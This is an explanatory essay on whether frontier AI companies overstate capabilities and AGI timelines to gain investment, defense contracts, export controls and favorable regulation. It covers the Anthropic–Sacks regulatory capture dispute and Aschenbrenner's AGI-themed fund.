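# Do frontier AI companies exaggerate their capabilities to win defense contracts and government favor?

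## What the companies claim and what they could gain by exaggerating

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, analyze data and operate a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are the American firms that come up most often in disputes over defense and government policy. They sell to the US government and lobby it. They also supply much of its information about AI, because they see their own models before anyone else does. Critics in defense policy, civil society and parts of the government suspect that this position tempts the companies to overstate how capable their AI is, or how soon much stronger AI will arrive.

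The stronger AI in question is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The field has not agreed on a definition. The earliest one listed in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) dates from 1997 and covers systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that now needs human intelligence. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare AI with a well-educated adult and propose using the test batteries that psychologists use on people. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, would accept a system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million, according to Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*. An agreement between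 OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added a financial test, about $100 billion in returns for early investors (The Decoder). One system could pass some of these tests and fail others, so whether AGI is near depends partly on the definition. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that the definitions mostly suit the finances of whoever offers them. That criticism fits the $100 billion test very well but applies much less to the psychologists' test batteries.

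### Capability, imminence and rival claims

A capability claim is a statement about what an existing model can do. For example, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the September 2026 launch of GPT-6 Astra that the model could fill out forms and "navigate across web pages often at superhuman speed" (Forlini, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, 2026). Anyone with access to Astra can check this by timing it as it fills out forms.

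An imminence claim is a statement about how soon AGI, or something like it, will arrive. In March 2025 Anthropic (2025) told the White House's science office that "powerful AI systems could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". "Powerful AI" is Anthropic's term for a system that matches Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, uses a computer as a person does, works alone on a task for days or weeks, and controls laboratory and factory equipment through digital connections.

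Anthropic's forecasts vary in strength across the submission and its public summary. In the summary, Anthropic wrote "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". This is a stronger claim than the submission's "could emerge as soon as", which would still be true if those systems arrived in 2035. In the submission, Anthropic also stated flatly that powerful AI will exist before the current administration ends in January 2029. Critics and defenders can therefore each quote a version that supports their case.

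Some claims are about what a rival, usually China, can do or is about to do. A week after Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) told the same office that "our lead is not wide and is narrowing". It cited R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that January, though it rated R1's reasoning as "at best on par with several US models".

Evidence against one kind of claim doesn't refute the others. If Astra botched half its forms, Brockman would be wrong about Astra, but a later model might still arrive on Anthropic's schedule. If the schedule slipped, that wouldn't show that today's models are weak. The same is true of claims about China. Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's, could be nearly as good as American ones even if the claim that Beijing is racing to build AGI is false. Transformer disputes that claim in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Its reporter found no mention of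 AGI in China's AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI blueprint, and no move by the government to pool computing power. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 does mention exploring paths to general AI, but cautiously. The Wire China also called the race story misleading in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025).

Vague terms also let a speaker turn a forecast into a description of a product. At the Astra launch, Brockman said of AGI, "I think we're there", and left readers to judge for themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) relays that he also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". No test could settle whether Astra was AGI.

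Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, has been just as unclear about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. In July 2026 he said it had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In December he said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to Sanders' *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026).

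Some of the exaggeration comes from outside the companies. In November, a viral clip presented Altman as announcing that OpenAI had achieved AGI. The Chinese finance site 金融界 explained in *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026) that he had actually said no clear line marks AGI's arrival, and that OpenAI had "absolutely not" reached the point where AI designs its own successors without human supervision.

### How a claim goes wrong

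Commercial distortion occurs when a company's claims differ from what the evidence supports because the company gains from the difference. It can happen with or without lying.

The best-known accusation of deliberate lying dates to 2017, when, according to The New Yorker, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. Futurism recounts in *Mutual AI Destruction* that when they pressed him for a source, he replied, "I've heard things". Kanchwala writes in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (2026) that intelligence agencies found no evidence of the program, and that one official who looked into it concluded that it was "just being used as a sales pitch".

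On that account, the claim had no visible basis. It is harder to tell whether Altman lied, because he would have given the same answer if he were passing on a rumor he half believed. Proving that he lied would require evidence of what he knew at the time, such as internal messages or testimony from whoever briefed him, which model tests cannot provide.

People can also be sincerely wrong in ways that benefit them financially. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, suggested in *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) that people who are very optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join companies investing heavily in them. Salvaggio, a much harsher critic of the industry, describes the same effect as a filter that sorts believers from unbelievers. This filter requires neither dishonesty nor wishful thinking, since each recruit may have formed the opinion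 before joining. Salaries and shares can then bias that opinion further.

Internal messages are little help in detecting sincere beliefs distorted by self-interest, because the speaker's private opinion would match the public one. A record of dated forecasts is more useful. It shows whether the speaker's confidence matches how often they turn out to be right, and whether their errors tend to be the profitable ones. It also helps to ask informed people with no stake in the answer. Academics are an imperfect comparison group, because if optimists leave for the companies, those who stay at universities will be disproportionately skeptical.

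Selective publication is the subtlest of the three because every figure a company publishes may be accurate. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests reasoning in unfamiliar situations, Astra scored 99.9% with an enhanced harness (the set of tools around a model) and 66% with the benchmark's standard one. Forlini's magazine, Fortune, had to clarify this difference in its story a day later. The advance was real, since even 66% was far above the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous best model, but someone who saw only the higher score would have overestimated it.

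TechRepublic, in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*, noted that the same launch omitted a score for one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work. The omission is awkward because OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economic work, although the missing score is not necessarily bad.

To detect this sort of distortion, an outsider needs a list of every test the company ran, including those it did not publish. Without that list, the outsider needs test results from a body that did not build the model and does not profit from the outcome. Two government bodies, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test frontier models.

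### What the government can give

Exaggerating their capabilities could help the companies get capital, government contracts, export controls that hold back rivals, and lighter or more favorable regulation. Different parts of the US government control these benefits.

Most of the capital comes from private investors, and Barfield notes that forecasts of AGI help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and energy. The government can help less directly. Congress can pass tax credits and fund loans, federal departments can guarantee debt or promise to buy computing power in advance, and the president can promote a project publicly. In January 2025, Altman told President-elect Trump on a call that the industry would achieve AGI during his term, according to three people who spoke to The Japan Times (2025). The two were preparing an announcement that would put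 OpenAI at the center of the new administration's AI agenda. Days later, Altman attended the White House launch of Stargate, a data-center venture, where his partner Masayoshi Son of SoftBank said that "AGI is coming very, very soon".

The term AGI once affected OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its biggest backer. Under the earlier terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until 2030 or until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had reached AGI, whichever came first. Willison (2026) traces that clause up to the new agreement of April 2026. By the time of the Astra launch, Brockman could say that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, so the clause was not his reason for announcing an "AGI era".

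Military contracts come from the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. It awarded Anthropic a $200 million agreement in July 2025. The General Services Administration arranges purchases for agencies across the government. Anthropic says the GSA got Claude for $1. That price makes sense only if the company expects something later, such as influence, a larger order, or agencies getting into the habit of using Claude.

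Export controls are limits on sending chips, models or technical knowledge abroad or to foreign nationals. The Commerce Department writes and enforces them through its Bureau of Industry and Security. Anthropic asked the White House to increase the bureau's enforcement budget. A company that trains models on American chips gains when its Chinese competitors cannot buy them. Nvidia, which makes the chips, loses those sales and has called the controls "misguided". Each firm's view of the Chinese threat matches its financial interest, which is a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

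Authority over regulation is more scattered. The president can revoke a predecessor's orders, as Trump did with Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and agencies decide how to apply existing law. Only Congress can enact the broad preemption that some companies want, which would override or block state AI laws. OpenAI conceded this in a footnote to its request for relief from 781 state bills. Companies can also benefit from stricter rules. In regulatory capture, a regulated company shapes the rules to serve itself, for instance by backing requirements that smaller competitors can't afford. Companies also disagree about preemption. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Anthropic urged Washington in June 2026 not to block state AI laws until federal standards exist.

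OpenAI's fifteen-page submission of March 2025 said that America's AI sector "approaches artificial general intelligence" and that China was catching up. It then asked for government-backed finance, faster federal purchasing, export controls against China, and preemption of state laws. The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China, with at least one in every policy proposal. This shows that OpenAI had a motive to exaggerate, but not that it did, because a company that believed every word would have written much the same submission.

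### Chronology

In 2017 China published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Altman reportedly made his pitch to the intelligence officials. OpenAI published its charter in 2018, and the National Security Commission on AI issued its report in 2021. In the autumn of 2022 the Biden administration imposed its chip controls and OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essay "Situational Awareness", the fight over California's safety bill SB 1047 took place, and a congressional commission called for an AGI "Manhattan Project", a call that *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, Trump revoked the Biden order, and Stargate launched. The companies sent their submissions to the White House in March, and the AI Action Plan and the Pentagon's AI contracts followed in July. Early in 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic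 over the limits it had set on military use. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking skills, and the new OpenAI-Microsoft agreement both date from that spring. An executive order on voluntary government review of new models followed in June, and Altman made his first singularity announcement in July. In September OpenAI released Astra, and Biddle published the Pentagon's contracts in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). In November Altman and Brockman called for AI labs to agree on limits to superintelligence, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman spoke of the singularity's eve in a podcast on December 6.

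## The case that AGI claims are made to sell

Several critics think money explains most of what AI companies say about AGI. Their argument, pieced together from their texts, has four premises: the companies need more money than their current sales bring in, claims about AGI raise what investors and officials will pay, officials can't check those claims, and present AI systems don't support them. The critics conclude that the best explanation for why companies make these claims is the money they bring in.

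No single critic makes the whole argument. The AI Now Institute, a research group that opposes the industry's concentration of power, comes closest in a 2025 chapter on the mythology of AGI. In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a Foreign Affairs essay, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) worry mostly about how belief in AGI affects US policy. Lindsay (2025), a scholar of international security at Georgia Tech, is the author of *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, written for the legal site Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) criticizes one influential forecast in detail. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models (LLMs), adds a charge against people outside the companies in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026).

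The critics differ on how dishonest the companies are. Horowitz and Kahn don't allege any deceit. They think the hype "has grown out of proportion", but they describe Altman and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as believers who have dreamed of superintelligent systems for decades and feared them. Kannegieter asks only for "intense scrutiny" of a forecast backed by financial interests. AI Now writes of AGI's "market-preserving function", which claims about AGI could serve whether or not the companies believe them. Marcus is harsher, calling the companies "dodgy" and saying they grew rich on "dubious promises".

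Lindsay goes furthest, calling the claims "motivated bullshit". He uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning statements made without caring whether they are true, unlike lies, whose tellers care enough about the truth to hide it. This is a useful alternative to lying and wishful belief as explanations, because it covers statements too vague to be false, such as Brockman's remark about AGI, "I think we're there". But none of these critics cites a message or witness showing that a company's leader said something he knew was untrue. The story of Altman's 2017 pitch to intelligence officials is still the most specific accusation of that kind.

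### The need for money

AI Now argues that AI companies improve their models largely by adding data and computing power, which takes a lot of capital, and that the promise of AGI "always on the horizon" keeps that capital coming. Lindsay cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that cumulative investment in US data centers would reach $3 trillion by 2029, and a McKinsey forecast that spending would pass $5 trillion by 2030.

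A company that depends on outside money has good reason to say things that reassure investors, because investors can lose patience. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that traders grew nervous in July 2026 about AI spending without clear returns, and that semiconductor shares had their worst month since 2002. AI shares fell sharply again in October, when investors re-examined how the industry would finance its data centers. Nebius, which rents out computing power, lost 35% that month, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*.

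However, the premise fits some companies better than others. Google can pay for much of its AI out of advertising profits, so if the need for money drives the talk, Google should talk about AGI less than its rivals do, or expect it later. In March 2025, the same month Anthropic gave the White House its forecast of late 2026 or 2027, Google DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, told CNBC that AI that can match people at any task was five to ten years away. The later forecast fits the critics' argument, though a comparison of two companies is weak evidence. But Hassabis also speaks freely about AGI, and Lindsay quotes him predicting "a kind of golden era" in which people colonize the galaxy.

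### What talk of AGI buys

Safe Superintelligence, the startup Ilya Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, is the best evidence that investors will pay for the prospect of AGI alone. AI Now cites a March 2025 Wall Street Journal report that put the company's value at $30 billion. It had no product on sale. Some of that value surely reflected Sutskever's reputation as one of the best-known researchers in the field, but investors were also betting on what he said he would build.

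The effect on officials is harder to establish. Horowitz and Kahn say the companies' declarations "have clearly had an effect", and they give examples. Senator Richard Blumenthal told a hearing in September 2024 that AGI was "here and now" and that the latest prediction was one to three years. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced a bill to require the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on AGI. These examples show that politicians took notice, but not that the government spent money as a result. The administration's AI Action Plan gave the companies much of what they wanted, but Horowitz and Kahn concede that it avoids explicit mention of AGI, so something else may have persuaded the people who wrote it.

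Rivalry with China is an obvious sales pitch that doesn't depend on AGI being near. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then CEO of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". Transformer reports that a QR code below it led to a letter with a five-point plan. Scale supplies training data to AI developers, so Wang stood to gain from heavy government spending on AI, and his slogan would work just as well on a president who thought AGI was far off.

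AI Now's own historical parallel supports the same conclusion. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, a program to advance AI in general. It hoped for new military capabilities and feared that Japan would dominate the field. The program failed even by its own standards. All of this was before the term AGI existed and decades before OpenAI. The episode supports the view that officials will overpay for ambitious AI when they fear a foreign rival, but it gives less support to the view that talk of AGI in particular persuades them to spend.

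Some of the officials AI companies sell to may not want to hear that AGI is near. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who warns of catastrophe from AI, wrote in *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* (2026) that many people at the White House "really want" it to be true that AI progress is hitting a wall.

Companies might also gain if AGI distracts lawmakers from the products already on sale. *AGI Hype*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers four cases, in which lawmakers regulate either narrow AI tools or AGI, and AGI either arrives or never does. If it never arrives, rules for narrow tools limit the companies' power, while rules for AGI let them profit from ordinary products with few restrictions. If it does arrive, the consequences for the industry are unclear under either kind of rule. A self-interested company should therefore want lawmakers to concentrate on AGI.

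The argument's weak point is its assumption that rules for AGI would not affect today's products. A law requiring companies to submit every large model for testing, for instance, would apply to what they sell now. The author does acknowledge that it is "impossible to present evidence on their intentions".

### What officials can check

Kannegieter admitted in 2024 that the answers to his objections might be "hidden behind nondisclosure agreements". He asked any company with a secret breakthrough to publish it, and said the leading labs "already publish many studies that advance narratives strategically beneficial to their fundraising". He had some reason to think the labs were hiding little, since Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had recently said that its internal models were "not that far ahead" of what the public could use for free.

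AI Now adds that people can't easily contest a claim that has neither an agreed definition nor a date. It also dismisses the available tests of progress toward AGI as "narrow, vague, and self-serving". One of its examples is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. "Self-serving" is hard to defend in this case, because neither organization trains frontier models, although Scale sells to companies that do. "Narrow" is a better criticism, because a high score on questions with known answers is weak evidence that AI will do the kind of thing the companies promise, such as cure cancer.

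The premise that officials can't check companies' claims holds for claims that AGI is imminent, because no one can inspect a system that doesn't exist yet. It has become much weaker for claims about current capabilities, because government bodies now test models themselves. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, by May 2026 the Commerce Department was even deciding who got access to the most powerful model in the world.

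Lindsay puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at "approximately zero". He doesn't sell anything that depends on the answer, which is a reason to trust his sincerity, but officials can't check skeptical forecasts like his any more easily than Altman's.

### What the models could not do, and now can

In August 2024 Kannegieter had good evidence that existing systems didn't justify talk of imminent AGI. GPT-4's accuracy in arithmetic never exceeded 10% once the numbers reached five digits. Models that had learned "A is B" could not readily infer that B is A. On ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that avoid language, the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. Kannegieter argued that tests like ARC are the ones that "measure what matters for AGI", because their answers can't come from training data.

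Horowitz and Kahn made a similar case a year later. They wrote that the most advanced LLMs still had many of the problems LLMs had in 2022, including shallow reasoning and no long-term memory, and that GPT-5 looked like "a normal advancement". Marcus published a longer list in the summer of 2025 and reprinted it in 2026. He wrote that LLMs made things up and failed at telling time, counting letters and making only legal chess moves. He saw no evidence that they could outcompete people anywhere except in "menial work, like autocomplete for coding".

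AI progress in 2026 has undercut this premise by showing that models can do far more than autocomplete. Using the standard harness, Astra scored 66% on ARC-AGI-3, a later and harder test in the series that Kannegieter relied on. That May, Zvi Mowshowitz described people working out how to "patch the internet" because Claude Mythos Preview was so good at hacking.

Opinion has moved toward taking AI's power seriously too, including in publications with no obvious reason to flatter the companies. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) told Defense One's military readers that AI was speeding up research and that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, Futrelle (2026) called for aggressive regulation because of the technology's destructive power.

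Lindsay's version of the premise still stands because it never depended on test scores. He expects machines to keep beating people at particular tasks, but he thinks goals, values and judgment remain human functions, so a military can automate its sensors and weapons without automating command. It is hard to imagine a benchmark result that would change his mind, which makes his view a poor guide to how fast the models will improve.

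Horowitz and Kahn's argument about adoption is stronger. Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1799 and Nikola Tesla developed alternating current in the late 1880s, yet most homes didn't get power outlets until many years later. Nobody captured the world market for electricity by being first. Even with stronger models, fitting AI into an army or a hospital is slow work. This counts against the claim, often made about AGI, that the first country to build it wins everything, but it doesn't show that the companies overstate what their models can do.

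### What is left of the conclusion

The argument depended mainly on the premise that the models were weak, since the other three premises establish only a motive and an opportunity. In 2024 the critics could say that the evidence was against AGI, so something other than evidence must explain the claims that it was coming. By late 2026 a person with nothing to sell could look at the models and expect AGI soon.

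Money may still explain when the companies speak, how they word their claims and how sure they sound, even if it doesn't explain what they believe. Horowitz and Kahn give Altman as an example. In July 2025 he said that OpenAI had found something that would "reshape the course of human history", and he compared its work to the Manhattan Project. The day before GPT-5 came out in August, he posted a picture of the Death Star. That same month he said AGI was "not a useful concept". The science can't have changed much in a few weeks, so the product launch may explain why his language did.

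Altman's retreat is also hard for the critics to explain, since people don't normally play down claims they are using to sell something. Eric Schmidt, Google's former CEO, made a similar turn that summer. He first said that people weren't hyping AI enough, then later complained that they were too obsessed with superintelligence. If talk of AGI reliably helped sell AI, we would expect both men to have kept it up. The critics would have a stronger case if they could show that company leaders' claims grow bolder before funding rounds or contract awards and more modest afterward. None of them has looked for that pattern systematically.

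### Leopold Aschenbrenner's bet

The forecast Kannegieter criticized came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. In June 2024 he published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay in which he predicted AGI as soon as 2027 and declared that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. By August he was raising money for an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, based on the same thesis. The fund made its first sale to investors that November, according to *Situational Awareness LP* (2026), a profile compiled from regulatory filings.

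Aschenbrenner's fund grew quickly. Goldman (2025), in a Fortune profile of him, put it at $1.5 billion in October 2025. A March 2026 filing shows $9.28 billion in regulatory assets, a measure that includes borrowed money. Reports of its size before the summer crash range from more than $20 billion to a peak of $45 billion.

Aschenbrenner had bet heavily on memory-chip and data-center companies, borrowing three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. When those shares fell in July 2026, banks demanded more collateral, and his forced sales pushed prices down further. He sold most of his public holdings to the investment firm Citadel at more than 10% below market value. Roytburg reports that the fund lost 67% that month but was still up 80% for the year. As of November 2026, it managed more than $10 billion, mostly in private investments, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational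 Awareness relaunch*. About $5 billion of that was a stake in Anthropic.

A suspicious reader will think Aschenbrenner is biased by his financial and personal ties to Anthropic. His shares in the company are worth more if investors expect AGI soon, and it is preparing to go public at a target valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In July, Roytburg reported that Aschenbrenner was about to marry the chief of staff to Anthropic's CEO.

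The newsletter *How Leopold Aschenbrenner Turned an AI Manifesto Into a $13.7 Billion Bet* reports that Aschenbrenner put nearly all of his own wealth into the fund. A sympathetic reader will take this as evidence that he believes his forecast, because someone who privately doubted it would have kept more back. Economists call such an act a costly signal.

Aschenbrenner published the forecast before the fund had taken any investor's money, so profits from the fund can't have produced his belief, but plans for a fund may have made the forecast sound more certain. After he invested, he profited when other people came to agree with him. His investment therefore makes the original forecast more credible and his later statements less so.

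Aschenbrenner would lose his own savings if he is wrong, but he also manages other people's money, and fund managers usually collect fees on that in good years and bad. By March 2026 the main fund had sold $1.76 billion of interests to 93 investors. He is now considering a relaunch with borrowed money, four months after borrowing nearly destroyed the fund. He could be doing so because he believes his claims about AGI or because he needs a comeback as a manager.

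The fund's results are weak evidence of whether AGI will arrive in 2027. Shares in chip and data-center companies rise when the industry spends more, whether or not the spending leads to AGI. The July losses don't refute the forecast either, since a less indebted investor could have held the same shares and waited.

### The charge of free publicity

Marcus extends the argument to "doomers", people with nothing to sell who warn that AGI could be catastrophic, and especially to those who say it is near. He accepts that most of them meant well and wanted to slow AI down. But he argues that their claims that LLMs would soon change the world gave the companies "essentially free publicity" and encouraged the White House to think the nation's survival depended on the technology.

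Marcus suggests that this is partly why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was so aggressive with Anthropic early in 2026, when Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use the company's models for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones without human control. But Marcus says only "perhaps", and he gives no evidence of what Hegseth had read or heard. The Pentagon might have behaved the same way if it simply wanted a useful product without restrictions.

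AI Now argued in 2025 that warnings of extinction make flawed systems look all-powerful and feed the idea of an arms race with China. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and calls AI doom "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". But the industry can't be the story's only source. As Horowitz and Kahn note, the computer science professors Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell have feared superintelligent systems for decades, and neither runs a frontier AI company.

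A commenter on *AGI Hype* who expects AGI soon answered the general charge. The commenter thinks that AGI is an extinction risk and that people should therefore stop building it. Dishonest people may exploit that prediction, the commenter wrote, but "that doesn't change my prediction that I think it's imminent". This is a fair reply, because a forecast can be true even if it helps Altman, and it would be strange to ask honest people to keep quiet about a danger because a company might profit. However, the commenter also complained that policymakers and funders hear that AGI is coming and ignore the request to stop building it, and Marcus agrees.

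Some people who warn of AGI also attack the companies' message. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the leading labs and the Trump administration for insisting that America must win at all costs. Marcus could answer that arguing about whether to race still assumes the race could produce AGI.

The change in US policy during 2026 is harder for him to explain. Zvi Mowshowitz says that by May the Trump administration had accepted, "kicking and screaming", that catastrophic risks were real and that the government needed a role in supervising the release of frontier models. Warnings that worked only as advertising would not have led to that change. But Mowshowitz connects it to Mythos and the scramble to fix security holes, so the people who had spent years warning about AGI can't claim much credit for it.

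## The case that warnings of danger are a bid to shape regulation

Marcus thinks that people who warn about AGI mostly advertise it by accident. Some opponents of AI regulation think Anthropic does it on purpose. They argue that a company benefits from calling its own product dangerous because buyers and officials conclude that the product must be powerful, and legislators write rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

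### Sacks, Clark and LeCun

The best-known version of this charge came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI and crypto czar. In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published a speech titled *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He described AI as a "real and mysterious creature". He wrote that when AI systems show signs of knowing what situation they are in, something is going on inside them that no one can fully explain or predict, which he called "inherently very scary". He added that his argument didn't depend on whether the systems are sentient.

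Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused safety groups of using their influence in California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country", as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

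In a podcast interview in April 2026, Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, accused it of using fear to market Claude Mythos Preview. This is a separate charge from Sacks's, because frightening claims can help sales even if no law passes. The digital-rights group EFF similarly says Anthropic fed public anxiety by calling the model too dangerous for public release and giving access to only a handful of partners. If that was marketing, it backfired in June, when the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models and the company shut the models down to comply.

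In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign, and Senator Chris Murphy reacted with alarm. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him. He said they were scaring everyone with dubious studies so that legislators would regulate open-source models out of existence. Developers of open models had raised the same fear in 2024 about California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

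### How rules could hurt smaller competitors

To comply with regulation, a company pays roughly the same for lawyers, safety reports and outside audits whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If these cost $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but 20% for one with sales of $50 million. The smaller company may have to cut research or sell itself to a competitor.

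Requiring developers to get a government license before they train or release a model would add delay. A startup would have to keep paying for staff and computing power while it waited, with nothing to sell. A large company could rely on revenue from its existing products, and it could afford to hire people who know the agency. Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023, so the suspicion predates Sacks's post.

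Limits on open weights could remove some competitors. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run or modify the model, and the developer can't recall them or see what people do with them. If a law required developers to shut down every copy of a dangerous model, Anthropic could comply because customers use Claude without receiving its weights, but a company that gives its weights away could not. Anthropic would then no longer have to compete with that company's free models.

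A company could believe its warnings about AI, be right about them, and still use them to push for regulation that hurts its competitors.

### What to look for in a bill

An honest company and one trying to capture regulation would issue the same public warnings, so the text of a bill and the record of who asked for which changes are better evidence of a company's motives. A company that wanted to burden small competitors would oppose exemptions for them. It would favor duties it already performs, which would cost it little and others a lot, and it would prefer government approval before release to penalties after harm. Once the law took effect, we would expect small developers to close, sell their businesses or stop releasing model weights, and large companies to gain market share.

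Most of these signs are missing from SB 53, the California law at the center of the 2025 dispute. It requires frontier developers to disclose their safety practices and protects whistleblowers. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and it doesn't cover a startup that just builds a product on Claude. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that OpenAI said after the bill passed that it could "live with it". If the big companies had expected the law to shield them from competition, more of them would probably have campaigned for it.

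Anthropic may still have gained an advantage, because it already published much of what SB 53 requires, so the law probably cost it less than it cost xAI or Meta. But those are also very large companies, and Sacks was talking about startups. His warning about a "patchwork" of state laws is a stronger argument, because following many different sets of rules is a fixed cost, and other states may not set their thresholds as high as California's.

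### Anthropic's reply and everyone's interests

Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said Anthropic would have preferred a single federal standard and had backed SB 53 only because Congress was slow. He compared the disclosures to labels on food and medicine, and said thresholds that protect startups could benefit "the entire ecosystem". He also thought modest rules now could prevent a harsh reaction like the one he believes held back nuclear power.

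Amodei responded on October 21 with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that AI should be "a force for human progress, not peril" and that he strongly agreed with Vice President JD Vance about maximizing its helpful uses. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) notes that he also listed Anthropic's work with government agencies. He cited the $500 million exemption and said Anthropic had no reason to harm startups, because they are among its most important customers.

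The exemption is the better of these two defenses. Anthropic benefits from startups that buy Claude, but it could still want fewer startups that train competing models. With the exemption in place, SB 53 does little to hold back either kind.

The accusers have interests of their own. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in technology startups, and venture investors generally gain when startups face fewer rules. LeCun worked for Meta, which had released the weights of its Llama models and would have been hurt by limits on such releases. Elon Musk endorsed Sacks's attack while running xAI, which competes directly with Anthropic. The investor Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", also has an interest, because his firm, Greylock, has invested in the company.

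Sacks and Krishnan also use fear to argue for the policy they want. Both warn that regulation could make America lose the AI race to China, and Sacks has called China the only other country able to "basically beat us in AI". If a frightening claim is suspect because it helps the speaker's case, their warning about China is suspect too.

### The September slowdown and the lawsuit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He acknowledged that critics accused Anthropic of hype and regulatory capture. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the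 brakes* that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Musk was among those who agreed, eleven months after he had sided with Sacks.

Sacks, who had left his job as AI czar in March but still chaired the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down on their own. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said they should stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and stop seeking an approval process that would replace product liability. Under product liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, so the threat of lawsuits is supposed to keep it careful. Sacks also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear was "becoming a panic". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas,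 2026) reports that he suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose departure set off the new concern. Anthropic's incentives can't prove that claim, which would need direct evidence such as private messages.

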